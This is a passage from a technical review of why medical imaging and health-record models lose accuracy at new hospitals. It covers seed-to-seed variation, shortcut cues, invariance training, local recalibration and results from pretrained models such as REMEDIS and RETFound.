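Models that counted as tied could also differ widely in accuracy. The breast ultrasound test set had only 156 images, so an error rate of 9.6% counted as tied with one of 21%. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a more sensitive test that compares two models image by image, only six of the other 49 copies of one abdominal CT design tied with the best on the test set. Some of the disagreement in this study therefore comes from copies that were worse, which a larger home test set would have revealed.

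On some chest X-rays, all the retrained copies in a group gave the same wrong answer because they had learned the same mistake. A hospital that treats agreement between copies as a sign of reliability would miss these errors.

Neither study tested its retrained copies on images from another institution, so they show how much models that fit the original data can differ, but not how much those differences hurt performance elsewhere. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which compares models that screen for glaucoma, is one of the few recent studies to test across datasets. It found that the seed noticeably affected results across models and tasks, and that some models with good average scores varied widely from run to run.

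*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* collects the seed-to-seed standard deviations from earlier studies of medical images. They ranged from 0.002 to 0.024 for AUC and the overlap between outlines, both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of those models had only a few hundred training cases, and the variation may be smaller for models trained on more data. The paper calls for a large experiment to settle this.

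### The loss that all copies share

The spread between copies is only part of what happens at a new hospital. The loss of copy k can be written as

lossₖ = m + dₖ

where m is the average loss over all the copies and dₖ is the amount by which copy k differs from it. Consider two pipelines whose copies all have an AUC of 0.95 at home and average 0.85 at a new hospital.

| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
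|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Worst copy at the new hospital | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Best copy at the new hospital | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Loss that the best copy avoids | 0.01 | 0.09 |

An external test of one typical copy would give the same result for both pipelines. In pipeline B, the developers could have avoided almost all of the loss if they had had a way to recognise the right copy. In pipeline A, changing the seed would barely help. Both would still meet a test for underspecification if the home scores were close enough together, because even an external range of 0.02 can be many times the range at home.

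Results on everyday photographs show that the spread in accuracy between copies of a model can be much smaller than their average loss. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. This more than twentyfold increase in spread is strong evidence of underspecification. But average accuracy fell by 56 points, and a copy two standard deviations above the average would have recovered fewer than five of them.

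Calling the other 51 points structural would be a mistake, because pixelation destroys detail and some of the loss may be unavoidable for any model. Another part may come from a bias that every run shares, like the reliance on the scanner mark in the two-cue example.

Changing the seed also finds only some of the near-optimal models. D'Amour and colleagues expect that varying other choices, such as the learning rate, batch size and data representation, would reveal a much wider range of behaviour. The spread between seeds therefore probably understates how much underspecification contributes.

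When models trained with different seeds all lose a similar amount of performance in a new setting, the cause remains unclear unless another model performs as well in the original setting and better in the new one. Such a model would show that the loss was avoidable, whether it came from a new seed or a deliberate change to the training. The kidney experiment hints that this may be possible, because a model trained without timestamps performed as well as the others in the original setting.

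### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) raised a serious objection to this argument in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models of many designs and tested them on both familiar and unfamiliar data. In most comparisons, models that scored higher on familiar data very consistently scored higher on unfamiliar data too. If that were true in general, the score on familiar data would be an excellent guide to performance elsewhere, and developers could mostly concentrate on improving that score.

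R² measures the fit as the share of the variation in outside accuracy that home accuracy accounts for, after both are rescaled. It was 0.997 for one pair of photograph collections and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For wildlife cameras in new places, it was 0.88 among models with pretraining and 0.54 among those without. Changing a model's design or the length of its training usually didn't move it off the line relating the two accuracies. The paper also cites similar trends in magnetic resonance imaging.

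Miller and colleagues show in a simple mathematical model how such a line could arise. Each class of image forms a round cloud of points, and moving to the new data shrinks the distance between the classes by a factor α, widens the clouds by a factor γ and pushes everything in a random direction. For a linear classifier, the result is

Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(home accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If α/γ is 0.7, every model with 95% accuracy at home gets about 87.5% elsewhere. The whole loss is shared, and no choice among the tied models would reduce it.

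The formula works because a random shift in a space with thousands of dimensions rarely lines up with the features that a particular model uses. In their random-feature calculation, D'Amour and colleagues aimed the shift at one model, and only that model got much worse. A new camera changes particular image properties, such as colour and sharpness, that some models may rely on more than others. Because these changes are neither random nor aimed at one model, neither calculation settles what will happen in a clinic.

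A simpler reply is also available, which is that home and outside accuracy can be strongly correlated across models of very different quality but not among models of the same quality. Suppose that home accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across a large collection of models, and that outside accuracy follows it with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 point. R² is then 0.99. But among the models that score exactly 90% at home, outside accuracy still varies by about 2 points in either direction, and home scores can't be used to predict which models will do better. Similarly, the 50 image classifiers above had nearly equal home scores, which were only weakly related to their scores on the damaged photographs.

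This reply preserves the principle but limits how much it explains. Where the points lie as close to the line as they do for the satellite images, models with tied home scores differ much less than good and bad models do, and a developer will usually do more good by raising the home score than by searching for a better seed. Underspecification explains a large failure only where the points scatter widely around the line, or where something could move a model off it entirely.

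In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) later showed that label errors, combined with features unrelated to the label, can make the relationship between home scores and scores elsewhere negative, so that the models with the best home scores do worst elsewhere. Medical labels do contain errors, as the disagreements among retinal graders show. However, the proof covers only linear classifiers and does not establish how often this happens with real clinical data.

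### Tumour tissue from five hospitals

One of the exceptions that Miller and colleagues reported was Camelyon17, a medical dataset of lymph-node tissue images from patients with breast cancer. The task is to determine whether the centre of a small image contains tumour. The 455,954 images come from 50 slides at five hospitals. Developers train models on images from three hospitals and test them on images from the other two, where the tissue is stained and scanned differently.

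Average accuracy drops sharply at new hospitals. A network in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) correctly classified 96.6% of held-out images from the three training hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% of images from the two new ones. In many versions of this task, half the images contain tumour by design, so 67.3% is not far above guessing.

*WILDS* (2020), the benchmark that set up this version of the task, also found wide variation among ten copies of a network that differed only in their seed. All ten were accurate on images from the training hospitals. At the test hospital, their accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, which usually puts the best and worst of ten about 20 points apart. Accuracy varied much less at the other new hospital, partly because the researchers had used its images to decide when to stop training. Some models did well at every hospital,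 but the training and validation data could not be used to identify them reliably. The researchers therefore ask for results from ten seeds on this task and three on the benchmark's other tasks.

Miller and colleagues found an even wider range when they also varied the network's design. Among models with 95% accuracy on data from the training hospitals, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Accuracy still varied widely after they averaged each model over ten training runs, so differences between seeds can't be the whole explanation. Some designs consistently did better at the test hospital than others that were equally accurate at the training hospitals. Starting from ImageNet weights didn't make accuracy at the training hospitals a better predictor of accuracy at the test hospital. Strong random alterations of the training images reduced the variation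 considerably but didn't remove it.

Camelyon17 may exaggerate how much models trained with different seeds vary. Its images come from only 50 slides, about ten from each of five hospitals, and thousands of images show the same piece of stained tissue. A model that misreads the stain on one slide can therefore get a large share of the test wrong. Miller and colleagues imitated this with everyday photographs by filling a test set with altered versions of a few originals, and scores on unfamiliar data became more variable. A test with many more slides might show a narrower spread between the same models.

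Teney and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that part of the loss was avoidable. They took a finished network from the *WILDS* experiments, froze everything except the final step that turns its features into a diagnosis, and retrained that step with different seeds. Accuracy at the test hospital stayed at 68.4%, give or take 0.1 points. From these results alone, anyone would have concluded that the data or the frozen features made the failure unavoidable.

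The researchers then trained 12 final steps together, with a penalty that pushed each one to rely on different features. The best of the 12 averaged 82.5% accuracy at the test hospital over six repetitions. Accuracy on the home test did not correlate with accuracy at either new hospital, so it would not have identified the better models. The network had already learned features that worked at the test hospital, but ordinary training of the final step had not used them.

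The 82.5% is an upper limit because the researchers used labels from the test hospital to pick the best model. The best model for one new hospital was typically not the best for the other. A small labelled sample may be enough to pick the model, since accuracy on 1% of the test hospital's images predicted accuracy on the rest almost perfectly. However, images from the same few slides would make that prediction easier than it would be with new patients. Such a network reaches roughly 97% on images from the hospitals it was trained on, so the better final step recovers about half of the accuracy lost at a new hospital. The other half could be structural or depend on features that the frozen network never learned.

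## Experiments that add constraints, varied training data or local adjustment

If a model fails at a new hospital because of underspecification, adding the right requirement to training should fix it without lowering its score on the home test. The models with near-optimal home scores already include a better one, and the requirement only has to rule out the worse ones. If the failure is structural, the same requirement should lower the home score, because it removes a cue that predicts the label there. D'Amour and colleagues derive the first prediction from their underspecification account, so experiments of this kind can count against that account.

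The earlier example with a disease sign and a scanner mark shows why the test is worth running. Suppose the developers train the model with both weights starting at zero, then train it again with the mark's weight fixed at zero.

| | Home error | Error at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mark always equals the sign at home: ordinary training | 0 | 0.5 |
| The same, mark forbidden | 0 | 0 |
| Mark carries extra information at home: ordinary training | 0 | 0.5 |
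| The same, mark forbidden | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under ordinary training, the two cases produce the same errors at both hospitals, so measuring the loss at the new hospital cannot distinguish them. Forbidding the model from using the mark makes the difference visible. If the mark only duplicated the sign, the new model makes no errors at either hospital. If the mark carried extra information, the new model does worse at the original hospital and better at the new one, and an error of 0.25 remains because the image doesn't show everything that determines severity.

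Real experiments are harder to interpret because a requirement can rule out useful signs of disease along with the shortcut. The home score then falls even though a better model was available. Noise in the home test can also hide a small loss.

### The kidney model without timestamps

The kidney-injury models relied on the hospital's testing schedule to different degrees, depending on the random seed. Kidney injury was about equally common at all hours in their data. But 9.2% of creatinine tests taken between 6 p.m. and midnight were labeled as kidney injury, compared with 6.2% of those taken between midnight and 6 a.m., when routine testing was far more common. The models could therefore use the time of a test to help predict the label.

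D'Amour and colleagues retrained the model without timestamps. It scored 36.8 on the home test, slightly above the range of 34.59 to 36.61 for the 15 copies trained with them. This was a single preliminary run, and changing the seed can easily produce a 0.2-point difference, but removing the timestamps did not hurt performance on the home test.

It also removed only some of the network's information about the time of day. A small additional classifier, which could read the network's internal values but not influence them, still identified the correct six-hour window with 85% accuracy, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four windows. The network could presumably infer the time from other patterns in the record, such as which blood tests arrived together.

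Shifting the timestamps can't affect a model that doesn't use them. Deleting the extra blood results, the harsher of the two original stress tests, still could, but D'Amour and colleagues don't report how this model did on that test. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the timestamps weren't needed in the original setting, but leaves open whether the model would do better at a hospital with a different timetable.

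### Training several models to rely on different features

Developers can delete a timestamp if they suspect that a model relies on it, because it has its own column in the data. They can't delete the colour of a tissue stain this way. Teney and colleagues therefore train several models at once and push them to use different features, without specifying which ones in advance.

Their method uses the input gradient, ∇f(x), which lists how much a model's output would change if each input value rose slightly. (The heatmaps in the COVID-19 audit used the same slopes.) For every pair of models and every training image, the method adds a penalty:

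overlap = cos²(angle between ∇f₁(x) and ∇f₂(x))

The penalty is 1 if both models respond to the same changes in the image and 0 if their gradients are at right angles. On its own, it has a cheap solution. An image has thousands of pixels, so each model can respond to a few isolated pixels of its own, and none of them learns anything meaningful. A further penalty keeps each gradient close to the directions in which real images vary, which the researchers estimate from unlabelled images. The full loss is:

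prediction error + λ₁ × overlap + λ₂ × distance from realistic variation

The λs set how much each penalty counts.

Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data, all four pictures agreed with the label. In each of four tests, only one picture agreed with the label, and the others were random. Ordinary training produced a model that learned the easiest picture, the handwritten digit, and ignored the rest. It was right 99.8% of the time when the digit agreed with the label and about half the time otherwise. With the penalties and some further refinement, the researchers obtained models for each of the other pictures. Their accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of that of models trained on data where only that picture agreed with the label.

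The training labels are not enough to determine which of these models is correct. Choosing between them requires more information, for example from testing them on labelled images from the new setting or asking an expert to inspect which image features each one uses. A pathologist might reject a model that relies on the background stain and keep one that relies on the shape of cell nuclei.

Averaging all the candidates, which avoids having to choose one, failed completely on the collages. Suppose four equally confident models each rely on a different picture, and only one picture still predicts the label. One model is always right, and the other three are each right half the time by chance. A majority vote, with ties broken at random, is right only 69% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues saw a milder version of this failure on heavily pixelated photographs, where the average of their 50 image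 classifiers never beat the best single one.

On the Camelyon17 tumour images, the new final steps recovered about half of the lost accuracy. The best model's accuracy at the test hospital rose from 68.4% to 74.6% with the overlap penalty alone and to 81.6% with both penalties. Teney and colleagues also report better performance on images from the training hospitals. These results are what we would expect if underspecification caused the loss of accuracy, and they are stronger evidence than the kidney experiment because the researchers measured accuracy at a real second hospital. However, they needed labels from that hospital to find the best model.

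### More images or more kinds of image

Adding training data from another hospital can automatically steer a model away from some unreliable cues, because a cue that predicts the label at only one hospital is less useful to a model trained on both. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia network on data from two hospitals, and it scored higher in Indiana than either of the networks trained on one. However, pooling the data also gave the network a new shortcut, which was to use the hospital the data came from as a cue.

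Ozkan and Boix (2023), in *Multi-domain improves out-of-distribution and data-limited scenarios for medical image analysis*, compared models trained on one type of image with models trained on several. The models had to name the organ in each image. For each combination of organ and image type, such as kidneys on MRI, the researchers withheld some or all of the training images and tested the models on that combination.

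The most informative experiment used handwritten digits on five kinds of background. Some of the models trained on a single background received up to five times as many images with that background. This raised their accuracy on familiar combinations, but they still did poorly on combinations that were rare or missing in training. The model trained on all five backgrounds did much better on these. Variety helped only when the added images shared something relevant with the missing ones. In a control experiment, the researchers arranged the classes so that the different groups of images had nothing useful in common, and accuracy on a fully withheld group fell to chance.

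The benefit was less uniform with real scans. On CT images taken from three angles, the mixed model was no better than the specialised ones on familiar combinations, but did better on withheld ones. On pictures from medical journals, which covered nine organs and six types of imaging, it had an advantage of about 10% throughout. Part of that advantage may have come from having more images to learn from. The researchers could not test this by repeating the digit comparison because they had no extra images.

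Part of the mixed model's advantage also comes from the test design. A specialised MRI model trained without any images labelled "kidney" cannot learn to give that answer, while the mixed model was trained on CT images of kidneys. The tests used combinations that were missing from training but came from familiar collections, so they don't show that mixing image types would help a diagnostic model at a new hospital.

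### Penalising differences between hospitals

Invariance training goes further than pooling. It discourages the network from representing an image differently depending on where it came from. The general form is:

loss = prediction error + λ × difference between hospitals

Methods vary in how they measure the difference between hospitals. Deep CORAL compares how the network's internal features vary together at each hospital. DANN trains a second network to predict the hospital from those features and penalises the first network when the predictions are accurate. GroupDRO, a related method, gives extra weight to the hospital on which the model currently performs worst, instead of using such a penalty.

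Penalizing differences in a feature's average between hospitals can go wrong when the hospitals have different patients. In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues used, a feature that was 1 for every X-ray with pneumonia and 0 for the rest would average 0.342 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH, because pneumonia was more common at Mount Sinai. The penalty would discourage the network from using this feature, even though it identifies the disease perfectly. One remedy is to compare the averages separately for patients with and without the disease.

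In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) compared such methods on 1,224 microscope images of mouth tissue. They divided the images into five groups and recoloured four of them to imitate laboratories with paler, darker, pinker or bluer stains. They trained each method on four groups and tested it on the fifth, with three seeds for each. All methods started from the same network pretrained on ImageNet.

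| Method | Average AUC | AUC in its worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.894 | 0.869 |
| DANN | 0.887 | 0.835 |
| Deep CORAL | 0.885 | 0.810 |
| GroupDRO | 0.880 | 0.783 |
| SICA, the new method | 0.906 | 0.892 |

None of the eight established alternatives had a higher average AUC than ordinary training. The ordinary run already included one form of varied data, because all its images received random colour changes during training. Making those changes four times as strong brought no further gain. The penalties did have one benefit, in that Deep CORAL's predicted risks for the unseen group were closer to the observed frequencies than those from ordinary training.

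SICA produces two differently coloured versions of each image and penalises the network for treating them differently. Its lead of about 0.01 is uncertain. Hua and Zhou estimated an advantage of 0.005 (95% interval −0.015 to 0.025) when they treated each group as one observation, which is the right approach for predicting results at a sixth laboratory.

Recolouring every image to match one reference palette gave AUCs between 0.827 and 0.883. Part of the reason may be that colour is a real sign of disease, since a simple model that received only colour statistics, with no shapes, had an AUC of 0.725. If so, removing colour altogether would inherently discard diagnostic information. The recoloured runs also omitted the random colour changes, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of recolouring.

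Invariance methods work by comparing training data from at least two sources. When Hua and Zhou trained on images at a single magnification, Deep CORAL and GroupDRO produced the same models as ordinary training, with every prediction identical to the last digit.

The recoloured groups still came from one collection, so Hua and Zhou ran an external test on 1,264 images of 150 patients from other institutions. The AUC was 0.58 with ordinary training and 0.50 with SICA, although both had reached about 0.95 on validation images from the original collection. The most likely reason is magnification, since tissue in the new images appeared about twice as large as in the most magnified training images. Making a model insensitive to stain does not correct for this difference.

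Results from this external test also varied widely with the seed. With ordinary training, specificity averaged 30.5%, with a standard deviation of almost 28 points. On images of a precancerous condition that was missing from the training data, the average predicted risk of cancer ranged from 35% to 99% across seeds. This variation is characteristic of underspecification, but a copy one standard deviation above the average would still have had an AUC of only 0.66, so the spread between seeds explains little of the fall from 0.95.

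### Requirements that hold only at home

The oral-cancer experiment shows that meeting one requirement may not help with another. D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in 100 copies of a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Copies that did well on negation tests were hardly better than the rest on antonym tests, and the correlation between the two kinds of test was only 0.1 to 0.2. Adding a constraint to pass one stress test that the team has thought of will therefore probably help little with the others.

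Requirements about a model's inputs hold at new hospitals more reliably than requirements about its results. A model that doesn't take timestamps as input can't use them at any hospital. But a model required to detect disease equally well in two groups of patients may not do so at a new clinic, because its performance depends on who the patients are and how the clinic photographs them.

Suppose that the scores of ill patients follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2.0 in group A and 1.5 in group B. Thresholds of 0.72 for group A and 0.22 for group B then give a sensitivity of 90% in both. At a second hospital, everyone in group B attends a clinic with an older camera, which lowers their scores by 0.5. With the same thresholds, sensitivity is still 90% in group A but falls to 78% in group B. The developers' fairness check was correct, but the second hospital would have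 to repeat it on its own patients.

### Adjusting the model at the new hospital

In local adjustment, a hospital collects some labelled cases of its own and uses them to correct the model it has, instead of relying on one model to work everywhere.

| Adjustment | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Too many or too few positive calls | Poor ranking, wrong percentages |
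| Recalibration | Wrong percentages | Poor ranking |
| Choosing among several trained models | Ranking losses that some of the models avoid | Losses that all of them share |
| Retraining on local labels | Poor ranking, a different definition of the disease | Information missing from the image |

Setting a new threshold is the simplest change. It roughly doubled the sensitivity of Boumeshed and colleagues' small retinal classifier on unfamiliar photographs, but it also caused more false alarms.

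A hospital still needs labels for about 140 ill patients to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points. In a screening programme where 1% of people are ill, a random sample would need about 14,000 people to include that many.

Recalibration changes the predicted risks themselves. A common version fits two numbers, a and b, to the local cases:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

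The logit of a risk p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A positive value of a raises every risk, and a value of b below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle. All ten methods in Hua and Zhou's main comparison understated the risk of cancer in the unseen groups. For ordinary training, the average correction was a = 1.52 with b held at 1, which raises a predicted risk of 50% to 82%.

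Much of that error probably came from the proportion of cancerous images in the training data rather than the change of stain. The researchers trained on equal numbers of healthy and cancerous images, while about three-quarters of the collection showed cancer. That alone would make the predicted odds of cancer about three times too low, which corresponds to an a of about 1.1. A developer could correct this part of the error without any labels from the new laboratory.

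Recalibration doesn't change how patients are ranked as long as b is positive, so the AUC stays the same. In the external oral-cancer test, 87% of the images showed cancer and SICA's ranking was no better than chance. Perfect recalibration would have given almost every image a risk of about 87%, which would be accurate on average but useless for deciding whom to treat.

If a model ranks cases poorly, the hospital needs a different model. When several candidates are available, a small labelled sample may be enough to choose one, as in the Camelyon17 experiment. Otherwise, the hospital can retrain on its own cases. Retraining can repair both underspecified and structural failures because the new labels come from the patients and machines the model will be used with, so its success doesn't show which kind of failure the hospital had.

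Retraining also needs more labels than the other options, although general-purpose pretraining may reduce the number. It requires a separate set of patients for a new test, and results from other hospitals no longer apply directly to the retrained model. The model can still learn local shortcuts, such as relying on differences between the X-ray machines on Mount Sinai's wards and in its emergency department.

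None of these corrections is permanent. In the British breast screening programme, a software upgrade made the old threshold unsuitable. A hospital therefore has to repeat the check after changes to its equipment, patients or definition of the disease. Once the model is in use, its alerts can also distort the new labels, as with sepsis and delirium. Scoring some patients without showing the results to staff avoids this problem, but those patients get no benefit from the model.

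## The case for general-purpose pretraining

Retraining on local labels has to be repeated at every hospital, while pretraining does most of the learning once, in advance. Many of the image models described so far started from ImageNet weights. The proposal is to pretrain much more extensively, on millions of medical images or patient records.

### From broad data to a better starting point

The argument for general-purpose pretraining begins with the variety of its data. If an eye clinic's only camera gives every photograph a slight green tint, a model trained there never sees a retina without the tint, so its training data doesn't determine how it will treat other colours. A collection from fifty clinics contains many tints, and blood vessels and bleeding look much the same under all of them.

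A network that has to summarise all these images should therefore learn to favour stable structure, such as the shape of the vessels, over the quirks of one camera. This is the most doubtful step in the argument, because information about the camera also helps to describe an image, and the network may record both.

Fine-tuning then starts closer to a sound model. In the earlier two-cue example, the disease sign and the scanner mark always agree at the home hospital, and training preserves the difference between their starting weights. The finished model therefore relies more on whichever cue had the larger starting weight.

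| Starting weights (sign, mark) | Final weights | Home error | Error at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0 and 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 1.62 |

With the same home data and loss, an initialization that favours the sign removes nearly all of the error at the new hospital, while one that favours the mark more than triples that error.

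Pretraining without labels can't set these weights directly, because it has no information about severity. It can affect how strongly the network's internal features respond to each cue. Say the features register the sign at strength 1 and the mark at strength s, and fine-tuning adjusts only a final layer whose weights start at zero. Training changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature, so the finished model gives the mark a weight of:

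w₂ = s² / (1 + s²)

If the features register the mark a third as strongly as the sign, w₂ is 0.1 and the error at the new hospital is again 0.02. If they register it three times as strongly, w₂ is 0.9 and the error is 1.62.

A final layer that takes a few hundred useful features as input has far fewer parameters than a whole network, so a hospital should be able to train it on fewer labeled cases.

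Even so, a shared starting point doesn't remove underspecification, as D'Amour and colleagues' ten retinal classifiers showed on the unfamiliar camera.

### One model for many medical tasks

*Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence* (Moor, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) proposed replacing most task-specific clinical models with models pretrained on images, health records, laboratory results, genetic data and medical text. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 500 clinical models, most of them for one or two narrow tasks. Such models typically need retraining to adapt even to different data for the same task.

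A generalist model of this kind would have three abilities that task-specific models lack. It could carry out a new task that a user describes in ordinary language. It could accept and produce any mixture of text, images and other data. It would represent medical knowledge and use it to reason about unfamiliar cases. For example, a doctor could supply the histories of ten patients with a newly discovered infection and ask whether an eleventh patient is likely to have it.

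These abilities would help with some failures that no fixed model can avoid. If hospitals use different referral rules, as the retina specialists in Krause and colleagues' study did, each could give a generalist model its own rule. Medical knowledge could also help a model choose between patterns that predict equally well in the original hospital's data. For example, a model that has learned what diabetes does to the retina could rely on bleeding rather than a scanner mark.

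But the paper only proposed this kind of model and didn't test one. Moor and colleagues acknowledged that existing models had only some of the three abilities, and that language models capable of some medical reasoning did not yet reliably produce factual statements. Evidence on whether pretraining helps at new hospitals has to come from narrower systems.

### Learning which two images belong together

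REMEDIS, a method from Azizi and colleagues, pretrains a network twice. The network first learns to name objects in JFT-300M, a labelled collection of several hundred million everyday photographs. It then trains on unlabelled medical images through contrastive learning, which teaches it to match two altered versions of the same image.

The program takes a batch of images and alters each one in two ways, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. The network turns every altered version, or view, into a list of numbers, z. For a view i and its partner j, the loss is:

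ℓ = −ln [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The sum covers every other view in the batch, including the partner. The temperature τ controls how much the loss emphasises the views most similar to view i.

A batch of two images gives four views. With τ set to 0.5, if a view has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to the other two, the fraction is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. If the view is equally similar to all three, the fraction is one-third and the loss is 1.10. Training lowers the loss by making partners more similar to each other and less similar to the other views.

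The choice of alterations affects what the network learns to ignore. Random colour changes make colour unreliable for identifying a view's partner, so the network is less likely to encode it. A scanner trace that survives the alterations helps identify the partner, because both views come from the same scanner and many of the other views don't. Contrastive learning can therefore strengthen or weaken the scanner's influence on the network's representation.

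### REMEDIS on six tasks

Azizi and colleagues tested REMEDIS on six imaging tasks and compared it with two baselines, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other on JFT-300M. The table gives the score on home data, followed by the score on outside data before any retraining on that data. The scores come from the 2022 preprint; a journal version followed in 2023. For skin conditions, the score is the share of cases in which the right diagnosis was among the model's top three. The other scores are AUCs.

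| Task | Home and outside data | ImageNet | JFT-300M | REMEDIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | US, Australia | 0.900, 0.738 | 0.923, 0.755 | 0.926, 0.763 |
| Diabetic macular edema | Thailand, Australia | 0.887, 0.685 | 0.891, 0.718 | 0.902, 0.731 |
| Chest X-ray findings | CheXpert, NIH | 0.818, 0.786 | 0.816, 0.785 | 0.833, 0.798 |
| Metastases in lymph nodes | Breast cancer, colorectal cancer | 0.856, 0.757 | 0.916, 0.791 | 0.954, 0.876 |
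| Colorectal cancer survival | Graz to 2007, Graz from 2008 | 0.714, 0.649 | 0.699, 0.664 | 0.748, 0.712 |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | UK, Chicago | 0.852, 0.700 | 0.869, 0.711 | 0.870, 0.725 |

REMEDIS had the highest outside score on every task. The clearest gain was in detecting metastases, where the outside AUC rose from 0.757 with the ImageNet baseline to 0.876. Switching from ImageNet to JFT-300M accounted for 0.034 of that gain, and adding the medical images for the other 0.085. Those images came from 10,705 cases covering 32 types of cancer. This fits the argument about variety, since the outside test switched from breast cancer to colorectal cancer as well as to a new hospital.

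The other gains were smaller, and most of the drop between home and outside data remained because pretraining mostly raised both scores together. For skin conditions, the drop was about 0.16 with all three kinds of pretraining. The average drop over the six tasks was 0.119 for the ImageNet baseline and 0.105 for REMEDIS, though this is only a rough guide because the tasks use different measures.

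Part of the drop for skin conditions probably comes from differences in the patients and labels, not from the model's features. The home cases came from a general tele-dermatology service, with labels from a panel of dermatologists. The outside cases came from clinics that focus on skin cancer, with labels from biopsies. A better encoder can't make the two patient groups equally easy to diagnose.

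Both baselines were also pretrained, so the experiment measures the benefit of adding medical images to ordinary pretraining, not the benefit of pretraining over starting from random weights. The outside data for colorectal survival came from the same institution as the home data but from a later period, so that task tests how well models handle changes over time, not a move to another hospital.

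For five of the tasks, pretraining used no images from the outside hospital or the later Graz cases. The network for macular edema learned from about 2.3 million EyePACS photographs before its developers trained it on Thai patients and tested it on Australian ones. Mammography is less clear, because the preprint lists unlabelled images from the Chicago hospital among its data, but its description of pretraining mentions only British and Indian images.

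Azizi and colleagues also retrained the models on labelled cases from the outside sites. According to the abstract, REMEDIS needed 1% to 33% of those cases to match a strong baseline across the tasks, although another passage gives 6% to 33%. For colorectal survival, REMEDIS reached the upper end of clinicians' performance with 43 local cases, compared with 380 for the JFT-300M baseline and 1,826 for the ImageNet one. This reduction matters because doctors have to follow each patient for up to five years to get a label. However, it applies only to training, and a hospital still needs as many labelled cases as before to measure the finished model's sensitivity.

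For some tasks, local labels also raised scores more than pretraining did. REMEDIS improved the score on outside data for skin conditions by 0.025 over the ImageNet baseline, and retraining it on all the Australian training cases added another 0.101. For macular edema, the corresponding gains were 0.046 and 0.085.

### A retinal model trained mostly at one hospital

Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023), in *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, used a different pretraining task. They hid 75% of each retinal image and trained a network to fill in the missing parts. To do this well, the network has to learn how the optic nerve and the large vessels usually look. The resulting model, RETFound, has two versions, one trained on 904,170 photographs and the other on 736,442 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section.

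RETFound's pretraining dataset was large but not especially broad. About 90% of the photographs and 85% of the scans came from diabetic patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The dataset did include patients from many ethnic groups and images from several types of camera.

The researchers compared RETFound with three other pretrained models of the same design. One was trained to name objects in about 14 million everyday photographs, another to fill in hidden parts of everyday photographs, and the third to do the same with retinal images only. RETFound did best whenever the researchers fine-tuned the models on one diabetic retinopathy dataset and tested them on another. None of these datasets were in the pretraining data.

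RETFound still lost a good deal of accuracy on new datasets. After fine-tuning on the Indian APTOS dataset, its AUC was 0.943 on APTOS itself, 0.822 on another Indian dataset and 0.738 on Messidor-2, from France. Between APTOS and Messidor-2, RETFound lost 0.205, while the small classifier that Boumeshed and colleagues built lost 0.189. The two results aren't directly comparable, because RETFound had to distinguish five grades and the small classifier only two, but there is no sign that the larger model had overcome the change of dataset.

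RETFound did worse at predicting strokes. *Artificial intelligence in stroke risk assessment and management via retinal imaging*, a review, reports an AUC of 0.75 on Moorfields patients for both photographs and OCT scans. In UK Biobank, the AUC was 0.59 with photographs and 0.56 with OCT scans, not far above guessing. The review attributes the drop to overfitting and shortcuts, while Zhou and colleagues point to differences in age, ethnicity and imaging devices. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Most of the pretraining images also came from Moorfields, which may have given RETFound an advantage there that it could not have in UK Biobank.

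The researchers checked for one shortcut. Older people have more heart attacks, and age changes the retina, so a model could predict heart attacks by estimating age. They compared patients who later had a heart attack, whose average age was 72.1, with four control groups whose average ages ranged from 66.8 to 71.9. With the youngest controls, a formula that used only age had an AUC of 0.63 and beat two of the pretrained networks. RETFound's performance stayed stable as the age difference narrowed, which suggests that it used more than age.

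RETFound also needed fewer labels. With 10% of the training cases, it predicted heart failure better than the other models, and on two retinopathy datasets it matched them with about half of the cases. But these advantages don't extend to every retinal task. *Detection of Disease Features on Retinal OCT Scans Using RETFound* found that RETFound performed about as well as ResNet-50, an older standard network, at finding features such as drusen (small deposits under the retina).

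### Health records over time and across hospitals

Pretraining also works on electronic health records (EHRs), where a network can learn by predicting what happens to a patient next. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, turned each patient's record into a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures. The network read the codes up to a given day and predicted those for the next day on record. The researchers then froze its weights and trained a simple formula on its output to predict four outcomes, such as a long hospital stay.

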